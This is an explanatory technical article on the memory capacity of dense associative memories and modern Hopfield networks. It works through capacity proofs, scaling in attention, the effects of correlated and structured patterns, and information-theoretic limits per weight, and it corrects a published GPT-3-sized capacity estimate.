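Krotov and Hopfield replace the square in the classical energy with a power $n$:

$$E(s) = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{M} (x^{\mu} \cdot s)^n.$$

The same comparison of signal and noise shows what this achieves. At a stored pattern, flipping one unit reduces the dot product with that pattern from $d$ to $d-2$, which raises the energy by about $2n\,d^{\,n-1}$. This is the signal. The dot product with any other random pattern is typically around $\sqrt{d}$, so that pattern contributes a change of only about $2n\,(\sqrt{d})^{\,n-1}$, in either direction. Raising $n$ thus strengthens the signal much more than the noise. The variance of the noise from all the other patterns is

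$$4n^2\,(2n-3)!!\; M\, d^{\,n-1},$$

where $(2n-3)!!$ is the product of the odd numbers from 1 to $2n-3$. It appears because high powers of a Gaussian variable are occasionally very large.

Dividing the variance by the square of the signal gives $(2n-3)!!\,M/d^{\,n-1}$, which takes the place of $M/d$ in the classical formula. The number of patterns can therefore grow in proportion to $d^{\,n-1}$ if the network may make small errors. For exact recall of a typical pattern, the limit is

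$$M < \frac{d^{\,n-1}}{2\,(2n-3)!!\,\ln d}.$$

Requiring every pattern to be stored exactly divides this by another factor of $n$. Krotov and colleagues also give a version that allows some errors. It requires the signal to be at least 2.576 times the standard deviation of the noise, so about 0.5% of the bits can flip in the first update.

| Power n | Every pattern exact, d = 1,000 | Typical pattern exact, d = 1,000 | About 0.5% wrong after the first update, d = 1,000 |
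|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 72 | 150 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 24,000 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 million | 4.8 million | 10 million |

Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, treat the limits for a typical pattern and for all patterns as the same in these networks. The two limits grow at the same rate, but their constants differ for exact recall. With exponential energies, the growth rates can also differ.

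Physicists and engineers had studied such higher-order interactions, in which three or more units act on each other together, in the 1980s. Krotov and Hopfield cite six papers from 1986 to 1988 on very similar models, including work by Baldi and Venkatesh, Gardner, and Abbott and Arian, and the capacity they report agrees with those earlier results. Their contribution was to connect these memories with the feed-forward networks of modern machine learning. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) later proved the limit for exact recall of a typical pattern in a closely related model with a slightly different update rule.

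Krotov and Hopfield give a small example of a network that can store more patterns than it has units. The network has three units and is given four patterns, (−1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, +1) and (+1, +1, −1), in which the third unit is +1 exactly when the first two differ. With $n = 2$, all eight possible states have an energy of −12, so the network has stored nothing. With $n = 3$, the four patterns have an energy of −24 and the other four states have +24. If the first two units are then held fixed, the third always settles at the correct value. However, the network cannot correct an error in an unknown position, because flipping any one unit of an unstored state produces a stored pattern, and the result depends on which unit updates first.

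Krotov and Hopfield also simulated a network of 100 units with 2,000 random patterns, starting from 10,000 random states. The formula for exact recall gives limits of about 11, 360 and 7,240 patterns for $n = 2$, 3 and 4. As expected, the network failed to reconstruct the patterns with $n = 2$ and $n = 3$ but usually reached one exactly with $n = 4$. With $n = 5$ or more, every run ended at a stored pattern. These runs confirm that the patterns are stable and attract other states, but they do not test whether the network recovers the right pattern from a damaged copy.

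A higher power $n$ may also make the network more dependent on a good cue. Sumedha and Singh (2026), in *Free energy landscape of Dense Associative Memory*, calculate that for $n > 2$ there is always a competing minimum that resembles none of the patterns. As $n$ increases, the state near a stored pattern becomes more accurate but its basin shrinks. When such a state first appears, about 7.5% of its bits are wrong for $n = 3$ and 1% for $n = 10$. The trend is more reliable than the exact numbers because the calculation leaves out how errors add to the noise. For the classical network, the calculation puts the transition at $0.64d$ instead of $0.138d$.

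### Similar patterns and correlated features

Unlike random patterns, real ones may resemble each other, and their features may be correlated, as when neighbouring pixels in an image tend to have the same colour. *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* cites results by Matthias Löwe in which the classical network's capacity for exact recall is still proportional to $d/\ln d$, but the constant depends on the bias or correlation of the patterns.

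Bielmeier and Friedland (2025), in *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity*, tried to separate the two effects in networks with steeper energies. Their networks had 784 units, and their energy used powers from 6 to 38 and counted only positive dot products. They tested black-and-white versions of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, and synthetic patterns with independent entries. They made the synthetic patterns more or less alike by varying how strongly the entries favoured one value. They then compared sets with the same average distance, where distance is the number of entries in which two patterns differ. A set counted as stored if one update left every pattern in it unchanged.

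In both groups, capacity grew roughly exponentially with the average distance between patterns. At the same distance, the network stored somewhat fewer digits than synthetic patterns, and the gap widened at higher powers. Correlated features therefore reduced capacity, but distance mattered more.

A rough calculation shows why distance matters so much. Bielmeier and Friedland give an average distance of about 112 for a large sample of MNIST digits, compared with 392 for independent, unbiased patterns. Two patterns 112 apart have a dot product of $784 - 2 \times 112 = 560$, whereas for independent patterns it is typically around 28. With $n = 6$, each similar pattern contributes $(560/784)^5$, or about 19%, as much as the correct one, so six that share the same wrong value at some unit are enough to flip it. With $n = 20$, it takes about 600 such patterns. For independent random patterns,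 the formula for exact recall gives a limit of more than 20 billion patterns even with $n = 6$.

Bielmeier and Friedland do not explain why correlations lower capacity at a given average distance. One possibility is that some pairs, such as two images of the same digit, are much closer than average and interfere more than the rest. Each set in their experiments contained only 50 patterns, so they could not measure larger capacities. Each test also started from an undamaged pattern, so the results do not show how correlations affect the basins of attraction.

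## How is exponential capacity proved, and how large is it in practice?

A modern Hopfield network with an exponential energy can store a number of random patterns that grows exponentially with their dimension $d$. This is possible because random high-dimensional vectors are rarely similar, and because the exponential gives one good match more weight than a vast number of poor ones. The number depends heavily on how recall is defined, the lengths of the patterns and the inverse temperature $\beta$. For $d = 64$, the same formula gives about 80 trillion patterns with $\beta = 1$ and about 1,800 with the $\beta$ that transformers use.

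### Why the exponential helps

Suppose each pattern has 64 random entries of +1 or −1. A pattern's dot product with itself is 64, and its dot product with another random pattern is typically about $\pm\sqrt{64} = \pm 8$. The classical energy squares these dot products, so the pattern being retrieved counts $64^2/8^2 = 64$ times as much as a typical other pattern, and a few dozen others can together contribute a similar amount. If the energy uses an exponential instead of a square, the pattern being retrieved counts $e^{64-8}$ times as much, or about $2 \times 10^{24}$.

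Typical patterns are therefore not the main danger. In a very large collection, a few patterns will happen to resemble the cue much more than the rest do. The probability that a random pattern has a dot product of at least $xd$ with a given state is at most $e^{-d\,I(x)}$, where

$$I(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1+x)\ln(1+x) + (1-x)\ln(1-x)\big].$$

For $d = 64$ and $x = 0.5$, which means agreement in at least 48 of the 64 entries, this is about 1 in 4,300. The probability shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows, so the number of patterns can grow exponentially before close matches become likely.

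### The proof for binary patterns

Demircigil and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem for the energy

$$E(s) = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{M} \exp(x^{\mu} \cdot s),$$

in which both the state and the patterns consist of +1s and −1s. Their criterion is strict about the result. The cue is a copy of a pattern with a fraction $\rho$ of its entries flipped at random, and one update of each unit must restore the pattern without any errors. This must work for all the patterns, with a probability that approaches 1 as $d$ grows. They prove that it does for $M \approx e^{\alpha d}$ patterns if

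$$\alpha < \tfrac{1}{2}\, I(1 - 2\rho).$$

The proof compares the signal from the original pattern with the noise from the others. The damaged cue has a dot product of $(1-2\rho)d$ with its original, so the signal is about $e^{(1-2\rho)d}$. All the poorly matching patterns together contribute less than this. Recall can fail only if some other pattern matches the cue about as well as the original. For any one other pattern, the probability of this is about $e^{-d\,I(1-2\rho)}$. There are $M$ patterns to restore and $M-1$ others that could interfere with each, so the probability of any failure is about $M^2 e^{-d\,I(1-2\rho)}$. This probability vanishes if $M$ is smaller than $e^{d\,I(1-2\rho)/2}$, which explains the factor of one half.

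| Wrong entries in the cue | Limit on α | Patterns for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.347 | 10¹⁵ |
| 10% | 0.184 | 98 million |
| 25% | 0.065 | 690 |

The first row gives the capacity of $2^{d/2}$ that later papers often cite, which only requires the patterns to be stable. For random binary patterns, this limit can't be improved much. A collection of $2^{d/2}$ patterns contains about $2^d/2$ pairs, and there are only $2^d$ possible patterns, so near-duplicates appear by chance, as in the birthday problem.

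Requiring the network to correct errors greatly reduces its capacity, but the capacity still grows exponentially with $d$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and a cue that is 25% wrong, the formula gives about $10^{28}$ patterns, compared with 9 for the classical network. But the theorem describes the limit of large $d$ and gives no minimum $d$ for a given reliability. It also covers only random errors, not the worst possible ones.

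### A guarantee for continuous patterns

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* extends the result to the network whose update is the attention formula. The softmax in this update never returns a pattern exactly, so Ramsauer and colleagues define storage differently. They place non-overlapping spheres around the patterns, one for each. A pattern counts as stored if its sphere contains a single fixed point and every starting state in the sphere converges to it.

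Their Theorem 3 concerns random patterns of equal length $K\sqrt{d-1}$. With a probability of at least $1-p$, the number of patterns that the network can store is at least

$$M = \sqrt{p}\; c^{(d-1)/4}.$$

The base $c$ is the solution of $c\,(a + \ln c) = b$, with

$$a = \frac{2}{d-1}\Big(1 + \ln\big(2\beta K^2 p\,(d-1)\big)\Big), \qquad b = \frac{2\beta K^2}{5}.$$

The theorem also requires $c$ to be large enough for the formula to give at least two patterns. If $c$ stays above 1 as $d$ increases, the guaranteed number of patterns grows exponentially. The paper calculates $c$ for two settings, both with $\beta = 1$ and a failure probability of $p = 0.001$.

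| Dimension d | K | Length of a pattern | Base c | Guaranteed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 13.1 | 3.1546 | √0.001 × 3.1546^4.75 ≈ 7 |
| 75 | 1 | 8.6 | 1.3718 | √0.001 × 1.3718^18.5 ≈ 11 |

These numbers are smaller than the dimension of the patterns. They are lower bounds, so the network may store many more, and the proof itself shows where much of the difference arises. It first derives a sufficient condition. If $R$ is the length of the patterns, every separation $\Delta_{\mu}$ must satisfy

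$$\Delta_{\mu} \geq \frac{2}{\beta M} + \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\!\left(2 M^2 \beta R^2\right).$$

For seven patterns in the first setting, this means no two may lie within about 20° of each other. Seven random directions in 20 dimensions violate this condition with a probability of about two in a billion, whereas the theorem allows a failure probability of one in a thousand. The exact probability for random directions implies that more than 300 patterns would satisfy the same condition with 99.9% probability.

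The final formula loses this factor because its derivation uses simplifying inequalities. One step replaces $1 - \cos\theta$ with $\theta^2/5$, although for small angles it is close to $\theta^2/2$. That alone can lower the capacity bound by a factor of up to $2.5^{(d-1)/4}$, which is about 78 for $d = 20$. The condition is also conservative, because it allows for all the other patterns being as close as the nearest one. These losses don't matter for proving exponential growth, which only requires showing that the base is above 1.

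The theorem also guarantees little error correction. The spheres in the proof have radius $1/(\beta M R)$, about 0.01 in both settings. Patterns in the first setting have length 13, so the guarantee covers only cues that are already almost identical to the stored pattern. The true basins may be much larger, but the theorem does not establish this.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for an attention head with standard scaling. With $d = 64$, $K = 1$, $\beta = 1/8$ and $p = 0.001$, the formula gives 0.3 patterns, but the theorem requires at least two. This requirement also fails for $d = 128$.

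### A sharper estimate

Lucibello and Mézard calculated the capacity of the same network in the limit of large $d$, without the losses of a worst-case bound. They consider $M = e^{\alpha d}$ random patterns with an average squared length of $d$ and ask how large the exponent $\alpha$ can be. Near pattern 1, the sum inside the energy again splits into signal and noise:

$$e^{\beta\, s \cdot x^1} + \sum_{\mu=2}^{M} e^{\beta\, s \cdot x^{\mu}}.$$

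The noise has the same form as the random energy model, a system with exponentially many independent random energies that the physicist Bernard Derrida solved in 1981. His methods show that, for large $d$, the noise is very close to $e^{\beta d \varphi}$ for a definite number $\varphi$. Since the signal and the noise are both exponential in $d$, the larger one dominates the sum almost completely. The energy is therefore approximately

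$$E(s) \approx -\max\!\left(s \cdot x^1,\; d\,\varphi\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s \cdot s.$$

If the signal is larger than the noise, the energy has a local minimum at the pattern, and one update recalls it. If the noise is larger, this minimum disappears and the state drifts toward the average of all the patterns, which is close to zero.

Gaussian patterns, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, give the simplest case. Suppose the state is at pattern 1 and has length $\sqrt{d}$. The signal is $e^{\beta d}$. The dot product with any other pattern is Gaussian with variance $d$, so its exponential has an average of $e^{\beta^2 d/2}$, and $e^{\alpha d}$ such patterns add up to $e^{(\alpha + \beta^2/2)d}$. The signal wins if

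$$\alpha < \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2.$$

This holds for $\beta$ up to 1. For larger $\beta$, the average would depend on dot products larger than any in the collection. The largest actual dot product, about $d\sqrt{2\alpha}$, then dominates the noise, and the limit stays at $\alpha = 0.5$.

That limit applies to a typical pattern. Among exponentially many Gaussian patterns, some are unusually short, and a short pattern has a weak signal because its dot product with itself is small. Lucibello and Mézard prove only a lower bound, within their analysis, on how many patterns the network can hold if it must recall every one. For $\beta$ above about 0.70, it can hold at least $e^{\alpha d}$ patterns for any $\alpha$ below $\tfrac{1}{4}\ln 2 \approx 0.173$. Their simulations suggest that the true limit on $\alpha$ is close to this value. With $d = 64$, the limit for recalling a typical pattern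 is about 80 trillion patterns, while the lower bound for recalling every pattern is about 65,000.

Spherical patterns all have the same length, so this problem does not arise, and the limit is the same for a typical pattern as for all patterns. It keeps rising as $\beta$ increases.

| Patterns | Result | Exponent α for β = 1 | Exponent α for large β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Typical pattern | 0.50 | 0.50 |
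| Gaussian | All patterns | At least 0.17 | At least 0.17 |
| Spherical | Typical pattern or all patterns | 0.62 | About ½ ln β |
| Spherical | All patterns, large-d form of Theorem 3 | At least 0.07 | At least about ¼ ln β |

The last row shows how far the guarantee of Ramsauer and colleagues falls below the sharper estimate. For $d = 100$ and $\beta = 1$, the large-$d$ form of their theorem guarantees about 1,700 patterns, while the sharper estimate is about $10^{27}$. The sharper estimate is less certain, however, because Lucibello and Mézard describe parts of their argument as non-rigorous, and the exponentially large number of patterns limits simulations to small $d$. The simulated thresholds do approach the predicted ones as $d$ increases.

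Storing more patterns also shrinks the basin around each one. For spherical patterns, Lucibello and Mézard calculated the largest angle between a random cue and its pattern at which one update still recalls the pattern. Raising $\beta$ increases this angle only until it equals the angle between the pattern and its nearest neighbor. After that, its cosine stays at $\sqrt{1 - e^{-2\alpha}}$.

| Exponent α | Patterns for d = 100 | β needed for the largest basin | Largest angle of the cue |
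|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.5 | 65° |
| 0.5 | 5 × 10²¹ | 2.2 | 37° |
| 1.0 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 6.9 | 22° |

If the number of patterns grows only as a power of $d$, the largest angle approaches 90°, so even a cue that only weakly resembles its pattern is enough for recall. These results hold for random cues. Proving recall from every cue within the angle would require a separate analysis.

### What attention's scaling does to capacity

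The results so far hold $\beta$ fixed while $d$ grows. Standard attention instead sets $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$, which weakens the exponential as the dimension increases. Lucibello and Mézard find that the number of patterns then grows like $e^{\sqrt{d}}$ rather than $e^{\alpha d}$. Here the limits for a typical pattern and for all patterns are the same, whatever their distribution.

For a single head with Gaussian patterns, suppose the query equals one of the keys and has length $\sqrt{d}$.

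- The score of the matching key is $\beta d = \sqrt{d}$, so the key contributes $e^{\sqrt{d}}$ to the softmax. For $d = 64$, this is $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$.
- The score of any other key has mean 0 and variance $\beta^2 d = 1$. Its exponential has an average of $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$, for any $d$.
- $M$ other keys therefore contribute about $1.65M$, which equals the contribution of the matching key when

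$$M = e^{\sqrt{d} - 1/2}.$$

The Gaussian limit $\alpha = \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2$ gives the same result with $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$. The capacity is about 1,800 keys for $d = 64$ and about 50,000 for $d = 128$. The leading term alone, $e^{\sqrt{d}}$, would give about 3,000 and 82,000.

This calculation applies a large-$d$ formula to a small $d$, where the transition from success to failure is gradual. At the calculated limit, the matching key has only half the softmax weight, so the output is half the matching key's value and half an average of the other values. A stricter criterion for retrieval would allow far fewer keys.

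| Criterion | d = 64 | d = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching key gets 50% of the weight | 1,800 | 50,000 |
| Matching key gets 90% of the weight | 200 | 5,500 |
| Matching key gets 99% of the weight | 18 | 500 |
| State stays near the key under repeated updates | 130 | 2,200 |

For the last row, the weight on the matching key must be large enough that repeated updates maintain it. Each update leaves the state shorter than the key because the state includes an average of many unrelated vectors, and this lowers the key's next score. Above the limit, the weight on the key keeps falling until the state reaches the overall average. The estimate assumes keys of equal length. The first three rows are more relevant to a transformer, which applies each attention layer only once.

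The limits for a trained head could be higher or lower than these. Vector length has the largest effect. If training lengthened the vectors enough to double all the dot products, the limit for 50% of the weight at $d = 64$ would rise from 1,800 to $e^{16-2}$, or about 1.2 million. But a query is rarely an exact copy of a key. If the query is as long as the right key but has a cosine of 0.5 with it, the limit falls from 1,800 to $e^{4-1/2}$, or about 33. Even among random Gaussian keys with $d = 64$, variation in length changes the limit for an individual key by a factor of almost four either way. Trained keys are also not random, so some may lie much closer together than this calculation assumes.

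### The best possible arrangement

Random placement wastes some space, because some patterns end up close together while other regions stay empty. Hu, Wu and Liu (2024), in *Provably Optimal Memory Capacity for Modern Hopfield Models*, asked how many patterns of length 1 the network could store if someone placed them as well as possible. Their criterion again uses non-overlapping spheres. If $r$ is half the smallest distance between two patterns, each pattern must satisfy

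$$\Delta_{\mu} \geq \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{2(M-1)}{r}.$$

The problem then resembles one in information theory, where signals must be spaced widely enough to tell apart after noise has moved them. A spherical code is a set of points on a sphere, and an optimal one makes the smallest angle between any two points as large as possible. Hu and colleagues show that if the network can store $M$ patterns in some arrangement, it can also store $M$ patterns arranged as an optimal spherical code. Known bounds on the size of such codes then imply that the best capacity grows as $c^{\,d}$ for some $c > 1$. Santos and colleagues had reported an upper bound with related techniques earlier the same year.

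Hu and colleagues call their result tight, but their lower and upper bounds match only in that both grow exponentially in $d$. For a fixed smallest angle $\theta$, the lower bound grows roughly as $(1/\sin\theta)^d$, while the upper bound has a larger base, so the gap between them also grows exponentially.

The result also depends on a large $\beta$, which Hu and colleagues describe as the low-temperature region. In a large set of vectors of length 1, the smallest separation cannot be much above 1, in any dimension. Their condition therefore limits $M$ to about $0.35\,e^{\beta}$. If $\beta$ is fixed, adding dimensions eventually stops increasing capacity, so $M$ can grow exponentially in $d$ only if $\beta$ increases in proportion to $d$.

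This limit also applies to attention. Keys of length $\sqrt{d}$ with $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$ produce the same scores as keys of length 1 with $\beta = \sqrt{d}$. For $d = 64$, Hu and colleagues' condition therefore allows at most about 1,060 keys, however they are arranged. This is below the 1,800 for random keys because the condition is stricter. Better placement cannot restore growth of the form $e^{\alpha d}$ if the scaling and key lengths stay the same.

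The arrangement of patterns can still matter a lot for real data, which often fills the sphere unevenly. Hu and colleagues study networks that compare patterns using a kernel, a similarity function, instead of the dot product. Their kernel first applies a trained linear map that pushes the patterns apart. In one experiment, they stored the 60,000 MNIST training images and used the test images as queries. With the ordinary softmax update, only 3.5% of queries ended with exactly one stored image receiving more than 1% of the weight, and 86.5% ended with ten or more. After they trained the map for 20 steps, all queries ended with exactly one, although the map had reduced the dimension from 784 to 200. The queries were new images, so the experiment shows less blending of stored images but does not test whether the network restores a damaged copy of one.

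### Capacity for structured patterns

Real data usually varies in fewer independent directions than it has numbers. A photograph of a face may contain a million pixels, but its pose, lighting and features vary in far fewer ways. In *The Capacity of Modern Hopfield Networks Under the Data Manifold Hypothesis*, Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2025) extended the method of Lucibello and Mézard to such patterns. They generate each pattern by multiplying a short random vector $z$ of $D$ numbers by a fixed random matrix, then applying the same simple function to every entry of the result. The patterns have dimension $d$, but they all lie on a surface of dimension $D$.

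Capacity falls as $D$ shrinks, even though the average distance between patterns does not change. A rough calculation for the linear case shows why. The cosine between two patterns is approximately the cosine between their short vectors, which is typically around $1/\sqrt{D}$ in size. If patterns of 1,000 numbers come from short vectors of 25, the typical cosine is 0.2 instead of 0.03. Positive and negative cosines cancel in the average, but the exponential gives most weight to the large positive ones. Capacity can therefore depend on a dimension much lower than the length of the patterns.

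Achilli and colleagues also treat independent binary patterns. Their method gives a limit of $\alpha = \beta - \ln\cosh\beta$ for a typical pattern, which is 0.57 for $\beta = 1$. As $\beta$ grows, the limit approaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, where the number of patterns equals the number of possible binary states. Demircigil and colleagues' limit for all patterns is half as large, because near-duplicates disrupt the recall of a few patterns at a much smaller $\alpha$ than they do for a typical pattern.

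*On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) studies sparse patterns, in which few units are active, in networks where groups of $n$ units interact. The number of sparse patterns these networks can store grows on the scale of $d^{\,n}/(\ln d)^n$, compared with about $d^{\,n-1}$ for ordinary random patterns. These figures count patterns, not information, and a sparse pattern contains less information than a dense one of the same dimension because most of its entries are predictably inactive.

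When patterns on a surface become too numerous to recall individually, the network can still learn the surface. Achilli and colleagues consider infinitely many patterns on a flat surface, each the product of a matrix $F$ and a Gaussian vector $z$. Averaging over all of them turns the energy into $\tfrac{1}{2}\, s \cdot (s - \beta F F^{\top} s)$. With $\beta = 1$, one update maps the state $s$ to $F F^{\top} s$. If the columns of $F$ are perpendicular unit vectors, this is the point on the surface nearest to $s$, which need not be a stored pattern.

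## Does exponential capacity mean exponentially many patterns per parameter?

Exponential capacity does not mean exponentially many patterns per parameter. A modern Hopfield network stores its patterns as a list, so $M$ patterns of dimension $d$ take $M \times d$ numbers. Increasing $d$ raises the maximum number of patterns exponentially, but each stored pattern still takes $d$ numbers. With $d = 64$, for example, a million patterns take 64 million numbers.

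### The cost of one more pattern

The list appears in the update rule, which Lucibello and Mézard write as an attention step with the full set of patterns as both keys and values. The capacity theorems establish how long this list can become before the patterns interfere too much, but they do not shorten it. In the table below, the ceiling is the largest number of random Gaussian patterns at which the network can still recall a typical one with $\beta = 1$.

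| Dimension d | Patterns stored | Numbers in the list | Ceiling on the number of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 million | 64 million | 8 × 10¹³ |
| 64 | 2 million | 128 million | 8 × 10¹³ |
| 128 | 1 million | 128 million | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 128 | 500,000 | 64 million | 6 × 10²⁷ |

If there is room for 64 million numbers, doubling $d$ raises the ceiling enormously but halves the number of patterns that fit. Reaching the ceiling for $d = 64$ would take about 5 quadrillion numbers, or 29,000 times the 175 billion parameters in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If a model used all its parameters to store patterns this way and kept $d$ the same, ten times as many parameters would hold ten times as many patterns.

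In an attention head, the stored patterns are keys from the context, so the capacity theorems don't apply to the amount stored in the parameters during training.

*Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2020) describes a network in which the list of patterns does consist of weights. The network has two layers. The first has $d$ feature neurons, which hold the state. The second has one hidden neuron for each pattern, and the $d$ weights between hidden neuron $\mu$ and the feature neurons are the entries of pattern $\mu$.

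During recall, each hidden neuron sums its weighted inputs, which gives the dot product of the state with its pattern. A steep function, such as a power or the softmax, amplifies the largest of these results, and the hidden neurons send them back to the feature neurons through the same weights. If the hidden neurons react much faster than the feature neurons, their values follow directly from the state and can be eliminated from the equations, which leaves a modern Hopfield network. The softmax version is the network of Ramsauer and colleagues, and therefore gives the attention formula.

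For a power $n$ and $N_h$ hidden neurons, the capacity is roughly

$$M \sim \min\!\left(d^{\,n-1},\; N_h\right).$$

With an exponential energy, the first limit is exponential in $d$, but the second stays the same. Capacity is therefore at most linear in the number of hidden neurons, and each hidden neuron adds $d$ weights. Krotov and Hopfield attribute the gain over the classical network to these added weights, each of which holds no more information than a weight in the classical network.

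The gain matters most when a task has many patterns of low dimension. One example is a collection of more than 140,000 images of handwritten Japanese characters, each 64 by 64 pixels. A classical network with 4,096 units has 8.4 million distinct weights and can store about 570 patterns. A modern network could store all 140,000 images, roughly 245 times as many, but it would need about 573 million weights, or 68 times as many.

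*Neural Computation Without Slots* (Bhandarkar and McClelland, 2025) examines a network with a fixed number of hidden neurons that receives items one after another. Once the network is full, new memories compete with old ones. The paper's version of the network spreads each memory over a small group of hidden neurons instead of giving it its own neuron. This version retains older memories better and the most recent ones slightly worse, but memories still compete.

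### Patterns folded into shared weights

Networks whose energy is a power do not need a list, because they can fold their patterns into shared weights, as the classical network does with its pairwise ones. For $n = 3$, the energy expands into products of three units, and each group of three has a weight

$$W_{ijk} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{M} x_i^{\mu} x_j^{\mu} x_k^{\mu}.$$

The number of these weights does not depend on the number of patterns, but it is much larger than in the classical network. A network of $d$ units has $\binom{d}{n}$ groups of $n$ units, or about $d^{\,n}/n!$.

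Bhattacharjee and Martin (2025), in *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise*, analyse this form of the network. They find that the accuracy of recall depends on the ratio of $\binom{d-1}{n-1}$, the number of weights that affect one unit, to the number of patterns $M$. If 0.5% of the bits may be wrong after the first update, their formula allows

$$M \approx \frac{1}{6.64} \binom{d-1}{n-1}.$$

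Each pattern contains $d$ bits, so the total number of bits stored is $d$ times the number of patterns. This total is $n/6.64$ times the number of weights for any $d$.

| Power n | Distinct weights, d = 1,000 | Patterns | Bits in the patterns | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 150 | 150,000 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 166 million | 75,000 | 75 million | 0.45 |
| 4 | 41 billion | 25 million | 25 billion | 0.60 |

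From $n = 2$ to $n = 4$, the number of patterns grows by a factor of about 166,000 and the number of weights by 83,000. The remaining factor of two arises because each weight serves four units instead of two. Counted separately for each unit it serves, a weight accounts for 0.15 bits in all three networks. (For $n = 3$ and $n = 4$, the capacities are somewhat higher than in the networks that Krotov and Hopfield described in 2016, because this version leaves out products in which the same unit appears twice.)

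Burns and Fukai (2023) reach a similar result in *Simplicial Hopfield networks* for networks that combine pairwise connections with connections among larger groups of neurons. The capacity of these networks is proportional to the number of connections divided by $2 \ln d$, or by $4 \ln d$ if recall must be error-free.

Folding does not save space here. For $n = 4$, a plain list of the 25 million patterns would have 25 billion entries of one bit each. The folded network has 41 billion weights, and each is a sum of 25 million terms of +1 or −1. A typical weight is therefore about 5,000 in size and takes more than a dozen bits to store exactly. Much of this precision contributes little to recall. In the classical network, keeping only the sign of each weight reduces it to one bit and multiplies the capacity by $2/\pi$, which gives about 0.19 bits per weight in the table's terms. Bhattacharjee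 and Martin find that capacity still grows as $d^{\,n-1}$ with one-bit weights, and that these networks can store more patterns than networks with exact weights in the same amount of computer memory.

### A limit for any memory

A counting argument shows that no cleverer design can store exponentially many arbitrary patterns per weight. Suppose that a memory must be able to store any set of $M$ binary patterns and must return only patterns from that set. Two different sets then require two different settings of the weights, since identical weights would produce identical answers. There are $2^d$ possible patterns and therefore $\binom{2^d}{M}$ possible sets. A memory with $P$ weights of $b$ bits each has only $2^{Pb}$ settings, so

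$$P\,b \;\geq\; \log_2 \binom{2^d}{M} \;\approx\; M\,(d - \log_2 M + 1.44)$$

when $M$ is much smaller than $2^d$.

For three patterns of 10 bits, there are about 178 million possible sets, so the memory needs at least 28 bits. Writing the patterns one after another takes 30 bits, slightly more than the minimum, because it also records their order. Gripon and Rabbat (2013), in *Maximum Likelihood Associative Memories*, derive the same minimum and simplify it to $M \times d$ bits for $M$ patterns of $d$ bits, which is accurate when $\log_2 M$ is small compared with $d$. For a million patterns of 64 bits, the more exact figure is about 45 million bits instead of 64 million. Even for $2^{d/2}$ patterns, the exponential number in the theorem of Demircigil and colleagues, the memory needs at least $d/2$ bits per pattern.

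Actual networks can use far more memory than this minimum. In simulations with a target error rate of 1%, Gripon and Rabbat found that classical Hopfield networks used between 16 and 111 times as much memory as necessary. A better design can therefore store many more patterns in the same amount of memory, but the minimum limits how many more.

The bound depends on the number of bits in a weight, so a weight with unlimited precision could in principle hold unlimited information. But the way a network recalls patterns sets a lower limit. *An attractor neural network architecture with an ultra high information capacity* (2015) notes that a weight with $L$ distinguishable values can hold $\log_2 L$ bits, whereas Gardner's limit of $2d$ patterns implies 2 bits per weight. That limit applies even to continuous weights, because each unit uses them only to compute the sign of a weighted sum.

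*Content Addressable Memory Without Catastrophic Forgetting by Heteroassociation with a Fixed Scaffold* (Sharma, Chandra and Fiete, 2022) describes a trade-off between the number of patterns a memory stores and the detail in each, within a limit on total information. If only 1% of the entries in a pattern are active, for example, it contains about 0.08 bits per entry, so about twelve times as many such patterns fit within the same limit. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) explains that correlated patterns also contain less unique information each, so a network can in principle store more of them without storing more information in total. The learning rule has to use the correlations, however, and under the Hebb rule they mostly add interference.

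### A Hopfield network the size of GPT-3

Confusing neurons with weights can produce a very large error. In a thought experiment, *Empirical Capacity Model for Self-Attention Neural Networks* (Härmä, Pietrasik and Wilbik, 2024) states that a Hopfield network the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could in theory memorise 3.4 billion sequences of 2,048 tokens. GPT-3's 500 billion training tokens would then fill only about 7% of that capacity.

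They use the classical formula for nearly error-free recall, $N/(2 \ln N)$, in which $N$ is the number of neurons. Putting in 175 billion gives

$$\frac{175 \times 10^9}{2 \times 25.9} \approx 3.4 \times 10^9,$$

which is their figure. But 175 billion is the number of parameters in GPT-3, and the parameters of a Hopfield network are its weights. A network with 175 billion neurons would have about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ pairwise weights. To find the network with 175 billion weights, one has to solve $N(N-1)/2 = 175 \times 10^9$, which gives about 592,000 neurons. The capacity is then

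$$\frac{592{,}000}{2 \times 13.3} \approx 22{,}000 \text{ patterns}.$$

| Meaning of "175 billion" | Neurons | Pairwise weights | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 175 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 3.4 billion |
| Number of weights | 592,000 | 175 billion | 22,000 |

The correct number is about 150,000 times smaller. The comparison is slightly unfair to the smaller network, because each of its patterns has 592,000 bits, while a sequence of 2,048 tokens takes about 33,000 bits at 16 bits per token. One pattern could hold 18 sequences, bringing the total to about 400,000 sequences. The best possible weights, which store 2 bits each, would raise that to about 11 million.

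The information bound is enough to show the error, without any theory of Hopfield networks. Storing 3.4 billion arbitrary sequences takes about $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bits, or more than 600 bits for each of the 175 billion parameters, but computers usually store a parameter in 16 or 32 bits.

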